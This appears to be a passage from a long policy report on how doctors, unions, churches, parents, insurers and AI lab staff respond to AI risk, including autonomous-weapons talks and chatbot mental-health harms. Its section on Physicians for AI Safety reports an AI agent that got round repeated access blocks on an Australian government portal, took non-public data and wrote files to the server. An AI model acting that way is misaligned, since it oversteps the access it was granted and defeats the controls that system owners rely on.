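By June 2026 the ICRC was describing autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Two months later its president and Guterres said that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting people on their own, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Both statements can be true if the weapons in use mostly attack vehicles, missiles and other objects. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

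Even when there are victims, proving the cause will be difficult. Doctors could diagnose mustard gas exposure from blisters, but the evidence that software chose a target is in the weapon's electronic records. The army that fired the weapon holds those records, unless the enemy recovers the wreckage with its memory intact.

Like autonomous weapons today, blinding lasers had hardly any victims when governments banned them, but eye specialists could confidently predict the injuries they would cause. The harm from autonomous weapons is harder to predict because it depends on how often their software will make mistakes in places where nobody has tested it.

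### The case for leaving the CCW

Campaigners treat the small number of victims as a reason to hurry, because they expect armies that have built their tactics around these weapons to defend them as they once defended mines. Beatrice Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) when states adopted the nuclear ban and later founded Lex International. She called the Geneva decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Løvold concludes that serious governments will now have to pursue rules elsewhere. Some former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider another process.

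The obvious models for a treaty on autonomous weapons are the mine ban, which Canada moved out of the CCW, and the nuclear ban, which the General Assembly sent to a conference that could decide by vote. Support looks promising, since 97 states had endorsed a total ban on mines by June 1997 and the campaign against autonomous weapons counted 98 supportive states in November 2026, although some of the 98 are only open to negotiating. Austria, which tabled the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and held an international conference on them in Vienna in 2024, could lead the process as Canada did for mines.

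Some supporters of a treaty wanted to keep negotiating within the CCW. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August 2026 the UN and the ICRC said the review conference offered "the clearest path available". The CCW includes the states that make these weapons, and a treaty negotiated elsewhere would probably lack the United States, Russia and Israel. After the conference failed, the ICRC expressed regret and repeated its call for binding rules. The new mandate may delay a move to another forum, because cautious governments can now say they would rather see what the experts produce by 2028.

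The case for leaving is still stronger than it was before November, because a majority gave up almost all of its proposed wording and did not get a promise to negotiate. A treaty that banned only weapons that target people would have the best chance, because it would not restrict missile defences. It would still be hard for Ukraine and its neighbours to sign. Drones that hunt individual soldiers are central to Ukraine's defence, and pilots steer most of them over links that Russia is trying to jam, which gives Ukraine a reason to make them autonomous. Five of Russia's neighbours have just left the mine treaty for less pressing reasons.

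### What Trump and Xi agreed

While the delegates were in Geneva, President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

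No written statement released after the talks recorded this agreement. Neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). China's summary was more general, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). When President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House did publish a statement, which Reuters quoted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

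Thorbecke calls a ban on autonomy in major military actions the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. Bessent explained that no major operation should start without a human involved. Both armies could easily accept that, because few generals would want software to start a war. Under such a ban, an officer could still order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose whom to kill, which is what the governments in Geneva were trying to regulate. On the morning after Bessent's interview, the CCW's members adopted a text from which Russia and the United States had removed any commitment to binding rules.

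## Doctors and frontier AI

Doctors had little medical evidence to add to the debate on autonomous weapons. They have more on frontier AI, since psychiatrists already see patients who seem to have been harmed by talking to chatbots. But the doctors who campaign on frontier AI have written mostly about disasters that have not happened, as Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) did about nuclear war in 1962.

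### The 2023 call for a moratorium

*Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was the best known of the early warnings. Of its five authors, Ruth Mitchell chaired the board of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and Carlos Umaña was the organisation's co-president.

BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* describes three ways misused AI could damage health. Governments and political campaigns could use it to watch and manipulate people, as the experts believed had happened in elections in Kenya, the United States and France. Armies could use it to kill "at an industrial scale" with cheap autonomous weapons. It could also eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade, and unemployment is associated with worse health. Of these subjects,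 doctors know most about how unemployment affects health, but the forecast of job losses has to come from economists.

The paper described artificial general intelligence that could improve itself as a larger danger, warning of what such a system could do with access to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons. It called for a moratorium on developing such systems until governments had regulated AI. The press release's headline made this demand sound broader than it was. The wording of the demand, as it appears in The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023), covers only self-improving general AI and would not have affected ordinary medical software.

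The article contained no new data, and BMJ Group labelled it analysis and opinion. Its clinical example was weak. It cited an "AI-driven" pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so that doctors undertreated them, but ordinary pulse oximeters have the same fault because they work by shining light through the skin. The article appeared two months after thousands of people, many of them from the AI field, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. No government has imposed the moratorium that the doctors wanted.

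### IPPNW and nuclear command

IPPNW has since focused on the AI risks closest to its work on nuclear weapons. At its congress in Nagasaki in October 2025, it set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat. IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* says the nine nuclear-armed states should keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack, decide on a response and send orders. IPPNW also rejects nuclear power as the answer to AI's demand for electricity, consistent with its opposition to civilian reactors, a position it failed to get into the 2017 ban treaty.

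The case against AI in nuclear command depends on the history of false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. IPPNW argues that people have prevented several such disasters by disregarding protocol, and that faster warfare would leave them less time to do so. But it also says that humanity has survived the nuclear age by luck, which weakens the case for relying on human judgement. A defender of AI could reply that better software might have recognised the false alarm sooner. The stronger objection to AI is that nobody can test such software properly, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to train it on.

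With the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, two of the nine nuclear-armed governments accepted the least controversial part of IPPNW's demand, that people decide on any launch. They have not agreed to keep AI out of early warning or the advice that commanders receive, where armies want its speed. Mitchell seems to think it is too late for that. In the October 2026 issue of IPPNW's newsletter, *Vital Signs*, she said that the integration of AI and nuclear weapons was well under way, and that "since that process cannot be reversed, we must eliminate nuclear weapons". If she is right, IPPNW has already failed to keep AI out, and AI has become another argument for abolition.

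This work has given IPPNW some new allies. In January 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, spoke at a webinar IPPNW ran with ICAN and the Pugwash scientists' conferences. In July 2026 IPPNW was a partner in a summit of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome, where it called for a permanent "firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons. IPPNW contributes its knowledge of what a nuclear war would do, but whether AI makes one more likely is a question for engineers and military planners.

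### Physicians for AI Safety

Three doctors founded Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026: Richard Armitage, the British general practitioner who had complained about his profession's silence; Esha Khurana, a psychiatrist in Pittsburgh; and Erik Jentzen, a German physician working in Basel. Their one-sentence statement calls preventing severe harm from AI "a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety had used nearly the same words in 2023 about the risk of extinction. The broader wording lets doctors who find extinction far-fetched sign, but it also makes a signature harder to interpret, because a doctor worried only about faulty diagnostic software could sign too.

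Physicians, trainees and medical students in any country may sign the statement. In the letter that Deaton reprints, Armitage names Ira Helfand, the IPPNW leader who co-wrote the 2019 article against autonomous weapons, as a signatory. The founders kept the statement short so that nobody would have to endorse a forecast or a policy. They want it to show that many physicians regard advanced AI as an enormous threat to public health, but neither the letter nor the founders' article for BJGP Life that October gives the number of signatures, and without that number the statement cannot show how widely physicians hold this view.

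The founders' own positions go further than the sentence. They oppose deploying advanced AI that lacks proven safeguards, and they support independent evaluations, disclosure of safety incidents and urgent national and international governance. These positions are still milder than the 2023 call because they would not stop anyone's research.

The founders' main example is an incident in Australia. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching public medical spending when a government portal for Medicare statistics repeatedly blocked it. The agent got round the blocks, retrieved public and non-public information and wrote files to the server. OpenAI discovered this in August and emailed the Australian agency at a public inbox on 10 September. The prime minister disclosed it two weeks later. Investigators do not believe the agent reached any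 personal information. The founders point out that the same behaviour directed at prescribing systems or patient monitors would endanger patients directly. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns computer security. The developer discovered the intrusion, and no doctor saw a patient harmed by it.

A year earlier, Armitage (2025) had proposed a similar group in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*. He wanted health professionals to document AI's effects on health as rigorously as IPPNW had documented those of nuclear weapons. He divided the danger into misuse, such as attacks on hospital computers or help with biological weapons, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues a goal in ways its makers never wanted. One example of misalignment was a system that is told to control infectious disease and quarantines everyone. He thought doctors could make these abstract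 risks concrete for politicians, because the public trusts doctors and doctors have experience explaining risk.

The comparison with IPPNW fails on the central medical claim. The founders recall IPPNW's case for prevention, which gave people information they needed when many still believed in fallout shelters and emergency hospitals. Nobody now claims that hospitals could cope if an AI escaped human control and set out to destroy humanity. People who reject the warning doubt that AI will do this, and medical evidence does little to address that doubt.

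### What the medical societies defend

Six American medical societies issued a statement about AI on 30 September 2026, a few days after Armitage began recruiting on the basis of the Australian disclosure. Deaton's post wrongly implies that the societies signed the one-sentence statement, which was about a different subject.

The day before, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told a summit in Washington that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without checking with AI. Kennedy argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which a doctor cannot read in six minutes. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped sponsor the event.

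The six were the American Medical Association (AMA), the American College of Physicians and the societies for surgeons, paediatricians, family doctors, and obstetricians and gynaecologists. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) quotes their reply that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They also wrote that AI had tremendous potential and that nobody should pit physicians against it. They were defending doctors' role in treating patients, and did not name Kennedy or any company.

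The AMA's policies have the same focus. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that the software assists a person. In 2024 it brought together 21 specialty societies to influence how AI enters clinical practice, and it later opened a Center for Digital Health and AI. In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society that lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that these include human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology. The AMA also wants clear rules on who is liable when clinical AI causes harm, and it has asked the Food and Drug Administration to regulate generative AI devices by risk.

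All of this is sensible policy for medical software, but it has little to do with loss of control or biological weapons. The AMA endorsed a ban on landmines in the 1990s, after Physicians for Human Rights lobbied it and supplied figures about patients. Physicians for AI Safety would need to win over an association of that size to claim to speak for the profession, and it has no comparable figures yet.

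### Chatbots, suicide and psychosis

Doctors have the most direct evidence of mental illness that seems to involve chatbots. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, because the conversation feels human although the user knows they are talking to a machine. He had no cases at the time. By the summer of 2025 he had heard from users and worried relatives, and Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had seen twelve people in hospital that year after they lost touch with reality while using chatbots.

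A case that other San Francisco psychiatrists published in 2025 shows how hard it is to identify the cause. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her chat logs, in which the chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her she was not crazy. But she had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered on antipsychotic drugs. Three months later she fell ill again, after stopping those drugs, going back to the stimulant and continuing to use chatbots heavily. The relapse is equally consistent with the chatbot causing her illness and with the other explanations.

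Østergaard and two colleagues then looked for cases more systematically, searching the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, or about one in 1,400, most often by strengthening delusions. This is probably an undercount, because few doctors ask about chatbots and fewer write down the answer. It is also unclear from the records what would have happened without chatbots, and some patients seemed to use them in helpful ways, for example as company.

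Sceptics argue that psychotic delusions have always drawn on the technology of the day, so patients who once heard messages in the radio now find them in a chatbot. Many psychiatrists think this comparison understates the danger because a chatbot, unlike a radio, can answer, and one that agrees with its user can supply new details for a delusion at any hour. A few dozen case histories cannot settle the question. Researchers would have to follow large groups of users and non-users over time and record who falls ill.

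Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher controls what the chatbot is asked. For a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues had thirteen clinical experts rate the risk in 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. In line with the experts' judgement, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions and never directly answered the very-high-risk ones. They were less reliable at the risk levels in between. On the high-risk questions, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78 per cent of the time, Claude 69 per cent and Gemini 20 per cent. The Boston psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as troubled teenagers to ten chatbots, which endorsed his harmful plans 19 of the 60 times he proposed them.

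These studies measure what chatbots write, and showing that the replies injure anyone requires further evidence. The studies also go out of date within months, as companies replace their models. A company can retrain a model on exactly the questions it answered badly, which improves its results on the next test but may not make users safer.

Chatbots may also help people. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Among users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than among those on the waiting list. But the researchers had designed Therabot for therapy and monitored its messages for safety, so the trial's conditions were very different from those of a lonely person talking to a general chatbot.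 The trial also compared Therabot only with a waiting list, which makes a treatment more likely to look effective.

The companies have the most complete evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large will hear from suicidal people. Doctors have access to far less data. The Danish team had 38 patients, while OpenAI could count hundreds of thousands of possible cases in a week.

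More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI produce those estimates and also judged its models' replies. They agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Even with full access to the conversations, then, doctors would not all agree on what a chatbot should say. Outside the companies, parents' lawsuits have made public some of the most detailed evidence about individual deaths. In the 1990s the surgeons kept the hospital records that campaigners and governments needed, whereas a doctor usually sees a chatbot user after the conversation and has to ask to see it.

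### Engineered diseases

Doctors also know about infectious disease, and many people fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. The medical argument for prevention applies better to this risk than to an AI beyond human control. The founders of Physicians for AI Safety warn of engineered pathogens that resist every existing drug and vaccine. Early treatment can save people exposed to anthrax, but it would not work against such pathogens. Epidemiologists could estimate how quickly an outbreak would fill hospitals.

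Most of the evidence on whether AI makes such a weapon easier to build comes from other specialists. In April 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners published a test of 322 practical problems in virology. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of the time, scored about 44 per cent. A randomised trial that summer was more reassuring. The research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus, some with the help of AI models and others with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, although the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither result is a good guide to the systems of late 2026.

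The second study was a randomised trial, the method doctors use to test drugs. But most physicians have never grown a virus, and they have no special knowledge of what a novice could learn from a chatbot. They are more likely to matter after an attack. A doctor treating an engineered infection might recognise that something was wrong, as the pathologists in Sverdlovsk did, but could not tell from the patient's body whether an AI had helped to design the pathogen.

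### Doctors as users and competitors

Unlike surgeons who opposed landmines, doctors who speak about AI face the suspicion that they are protecting their income, because they may lose work to it. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in the AMA's journal, *JAMA*, that AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks, from taking a patient's history to managing chronic disease. They expected AI working alone to do better than a doctor assisted by AI, and thought it could be ready for some or many such tasks by 2030. They also feared that doctors would lose their skills by relying on it.

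John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the cited studies were simulations and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The first objection is about evidence and deserves an answer, but the second comes close to defining medicine as whatever doctors do. Khosla has an interest too, since his firm was an early investor in OpenAI. Readers who distrust both sides can look at the studies, but few voters will. They are likely to see a profession defending its territory, and they may see its warnings about catastrophic risk the same way.

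Doctors also benefit from AI, which gives them a reason to play down its dangers. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians released in 2026, 81 per cent used AI professionally, more than twice the 2023 share. Federspiel and colleagues had already noted that parts of the health community "espouse the benefits of AI", according to Axios. Because the two interests conflict, they do not bias doctors in a single direction. They are more likely to keep medical associations focused on AI in the clinic, where members have the most at stake, and away from the wider risks, which members disagree about or have not considered.

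The best reply is that people who use a technology know things about it that outsiders do not. Armitage (2026), in *AI for dummies (like me)*, points out that general practitioners already use AI software that writes up consultations and predicts risk. In his recruiting letter, he adds that many signatories use AI in their work "to great benefit", which makes it harder to dismiss them as enemies of technology. A doctor who checks an AI's notes every day learns which mistakes it makes and how easily a tired colleague misses them. That knowledge is relevant to any proposal to keep AI safe by having a person approve its decisions, including proposals for an officer to approve targets chosen by software.

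However, doctors know AI through commercial products set up for medicine, while the most worrying behaviour, such as an agent getting round the blocks on the Australian portal, shows up in developers' logs. A physician may be an excellent judge of whether people keep checking a machine that is usually right, but have no better idea than anyone else what the next model will do when it meets a barrier.

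## Unions, churches, parents and other outside groups

Unions, churches, parents and insurers want a say over AI, as doctors do, and some have already changed contracts, products or state laws. Most of those changes concern particular uses of AI, such as copying an actor's face or chatting with a teenager. Effects on what the frontier companies build are much harder to find. The table compares these outside groups and adds laboratory staff, who are insiders.

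| Group | What it knows | What it can withhold | Whom it reaches | What it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | How AI alters particular jobs | Labour, from employers who use AI | Members, employers, politicians | Contract terms on replicas and scripts |
| Churches | Moral teaching, pastoral experience | Moral approval | Believers in most countries, conservatives included | Public debate |
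| Parents | What chatbots wrote to their children | Very little | Juries, state legislators, reporters | Age limits, parental controls, state laws |
| Insurers | How to price losses | Cover | Company boards | Terms of some business policies |
| Laboratory staff | Unreleased models | Rare skills | Executives, legislators, reporters | Public attention, perhaps company policy |

### Unions

Film and television actors have won some of the most precise rules on AI. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023, partly because members feared that studios would scan them once and reuse the scan indefinitely. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio that makes a digital replica of an actor during a production must get the actor's consent, describe the intended use in reasonable detail, and pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. The Writers Guild struck for 148 days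 that year and won a rule barring studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI.

The actors knew where a producer could save money by copying them, but their strike mattered more because the studios had films to finish. Frontier AI companies do not employ actors, so an actors' strike would not interrupt their work. Neither contract settled whether AI companies may train on old films and scripts.

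The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has won a concession from a frontier company once, through publicity. In the autumn of 2025, users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. He complained to the union, and in October OpenAI joined Cranston, the union and two talent agencies in a statement promising stronger protection for people's voices and likenesses. The concession limited what users could make with the model but did not affect OpenAI's plans for the next one.

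Other unions have mixed interests. The American Federation of Teachers endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, eight months after announcing an academy to train teachers in AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, has partnered with Microsoft since 2023. The declaration's list of organisations includes the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute but not the federation itself. Electricians and other building workers earn good wages from data centres. Unions that take the companies' money can still criticise them but are unlikely to ask them to stop.

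Unions occasionally take up dangers unrelated to jobs. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but he vetoed it.

### Churches

Pope Leo XIV can reach people in almost every country, including many who would never listen to a union. In May 2026 he devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of teaching, to AI. According to PBS, he appealed several times to developers and political leaders to slow down and reflect. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch and welcomed the criticism. The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* traces the Vatican's talks with Silicon Valley executives back nearly a decade.

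Leo's demands have become more specific. On 30 October he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the ethical principles were already known and the most urgent task was to identify international institutions that could apply them, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. The OPCW is such an institution for chemical weapons, but governments created it only after agreeing on a ban.

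Pope Leo has called for action on AI without presenting himself as a prophet of disaster. He told journalists in September that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*). That tone may win him a wider hearing, but it has not won over Washington. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said he had not known that "tech editorializing was part of the role of being pope" (America Magazine, 2026). Some Catholics who work with AI also doubt that the Pope should try to slow it. Brian Patrick Green, a liaison between the Vatican and developers, wanted the Church to speed up its moral reflection but not use its authority to hold back the technology, according to Religion News Service.

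Evangelical leaders reach conservative Americans, whom the Republican Party cannot easily ignore. The public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published a statement on AI ethics in 2019, long before most politicians took an interest, according to The Baptist Paper. In October 2025 Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed a statement in Rome with other Christian and Jewish leaders. Its "moral red line" was that nobody should develop superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

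Those conditions closely match a statement, also signed by Kim, that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, had released the day before. The institute also co-sponsored the Pope's October meeting and supports a project to write AI teaching materials for pastors and imams, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The churches mostly bring borrowed ideas to a wider audience. PSR also borrowed, taking its war scenario from Congress, but it added its own calculation about doctors and patients.

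The companies have also sought out religious leaders. In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Mormon groups, among others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that religious leaders also helped with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its model should behave. Few outsiders have been so closely involved in shaping a frontier model. But Anthropic chose these advisers and can ignore their advice. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, called such efforts "at best" a distraction, and Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that they start from the assumption that companies will build these systems.

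### Parents

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so there was no trial and other courts have no verdict from this case to follow.

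Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died and they found his conversations with ChatGPT. According to their complaint, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times and OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had got round its safeguards. The transcripts could not prove what caused his death.

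The companies reacted quickly. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations that November. California's law on companion chatbots, which Garcia supported, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and take steps to keep sexual material from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. On the day Newsom signed the law, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms.

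Parents did better on the timing test than doctors did in most of the weapons cases, because a grieving family could identify the company, the product and the messages. Their influence does not easily extend to frontier development, since a company can set an age limit on a product without changing the model underneath. But the Raines also allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o, then its main model, ahead of a Google launch. If courts made companies pay for rushed testing, every developer would have a reason to take longer before a release.

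### Insurers

Insurers can decline to cover a risk without persuading a government to act. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. If many insurers excluded such claims, hospitals, banks and other customers would hesitate to rely on AI, and developers would lose sales.

Insurers have made dangerous machinery safer before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered and refused to insure unsafe ones. But it could learn from a long record of explosions, and there is no such record for an AI that escapes control. Insurers also have no reason to price a disaster so large that it would bankrupt them along with their customers.

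When insurers refuse to cover a risk in full, the government may cover part of it instead. In the 1950s, insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear reactor accident, so Congress passed a law in 1957 under which private insurers covered the first $60 million, the government covered the next $500 million, and nobody was liable for more. With this subsidy, the reactors went ahead. Rich companies may not need insurers at all. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and it continued to train models.

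### The two coalition statements

The Future of Life Institute organised both of the main joint statements. The first, *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg reported it on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

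The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists as signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. Beatrice Fihn, the former head of ICAN, also signed. The demand is simple, as the landmine campaign's was, but nobody has settled who would certify a scientific consensus or how an inspector would recognise superintelligence in development. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

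Unions and parents' groups had a larger part in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its supporters completed the text in New Orleans in January 2026 and published it on 4 March. Besides the teachers, the actors and the AFL-CIO's institute, the supporters included Parents RISE!, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader both endorsed the declaration.

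*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles, including a ban on superintelligence on much the same two conditions, off-switches for powerful systems, and a ban on systems designed to replicate or improve themselves. Others concern monopolies, addictive chatbots, data rights, labels for AI-generated content and criminal penalties for some executives. Signatories say only that they agree with "the spirit" of these principles. The list is probably long because each partner brought its own concerns. A parents' group could sign because of the clauses on children without being willing to spend money or political favours on superintelligence. By contrast, the founders of the landmine campaign had all agreed to work for one ban.

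The institute has also paid for an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, co-founded the separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and plans to work with countries other than the United States and China. That resembles Canada's approach to landmines, though those countries do not build most of the AI systems in question.

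Some groups share the coalition's fears but distrust others who voice them. In September 2026, when the heads of several frontier companies were calling for a pause, the digital rights group Fight for the Future, which is not on the declaration's list, took the danger seriously but distrusted the executives. Its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *Statement* (2026) that Congress should act but "shouldn't just do whatever the AI bros tell them to". She feared rules that would entrench the largest companies and undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The declaration's supporters also object to companies influencing their own regulation. But critics of AI disagree about open models. Some of those most worried about catastrophe want to restrict them because nobody can recall a model after its release.

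### What the polls measure

By autumn 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73 per cent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in all five.

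These results show that concern about AI is widespread, but not that it is strong. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, and "somewhat concerned" can include people who rarely think about the subject. Pollsters could better measure the strength of concern by asking people to rank AI against prices or health care, or by asking whether it would change their vote.

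The Future of Life Institute's own polls need more care. In 2025 only 5 per cent of respondents supported unregulated development, and the institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that conclusion, because the question was about regulation and the other 95 per cent included people who were unsure. More directly, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey in which 1,004 likely voters were shown pairs of opposing statements. In that survey, 83 per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but few people would probably choose the opposite statement.

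The *Statement on Superintelligence* has more than 70,000 signatures, a large number for a technical subject but far fewer than one for every thousand American adults. Politicians could learn more about how people might vote from the Women Strike for Peace marches of 1961 than they can from online signatures.

### Laboratory staff

The people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown at the time. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub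 Pachocki.

Their request recalls the seismic stations of 1986, since a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have too. But a staff letter that chief executives also sign is not a protest against management. Some employees have gone further. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". Bengio then urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, although a mass departure would also remove the people most likely to object from inside.

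Politicians pay attention to such warnings. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a congresswoman asked in November how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies had to speak out before Congress regulated the industry. She was relying on insiders, as legislators had relied on doctors to explain the effects of a bomb.

Employees can also withhold work that the companies cannot easily replace. In 2018 thousands of Google staff objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse, though other contractors took over the work. The most effective threat to resign from a frontier company concerned its leadership. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they might leave unless the board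 reinstated him, and he returned within days.

Staff at AI laboratories are no substitute for outside groups, because many own shares in their companies and confidentiality limits what they can reveal. Those who resign can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date within months.

### Signs of an effect on frontier development

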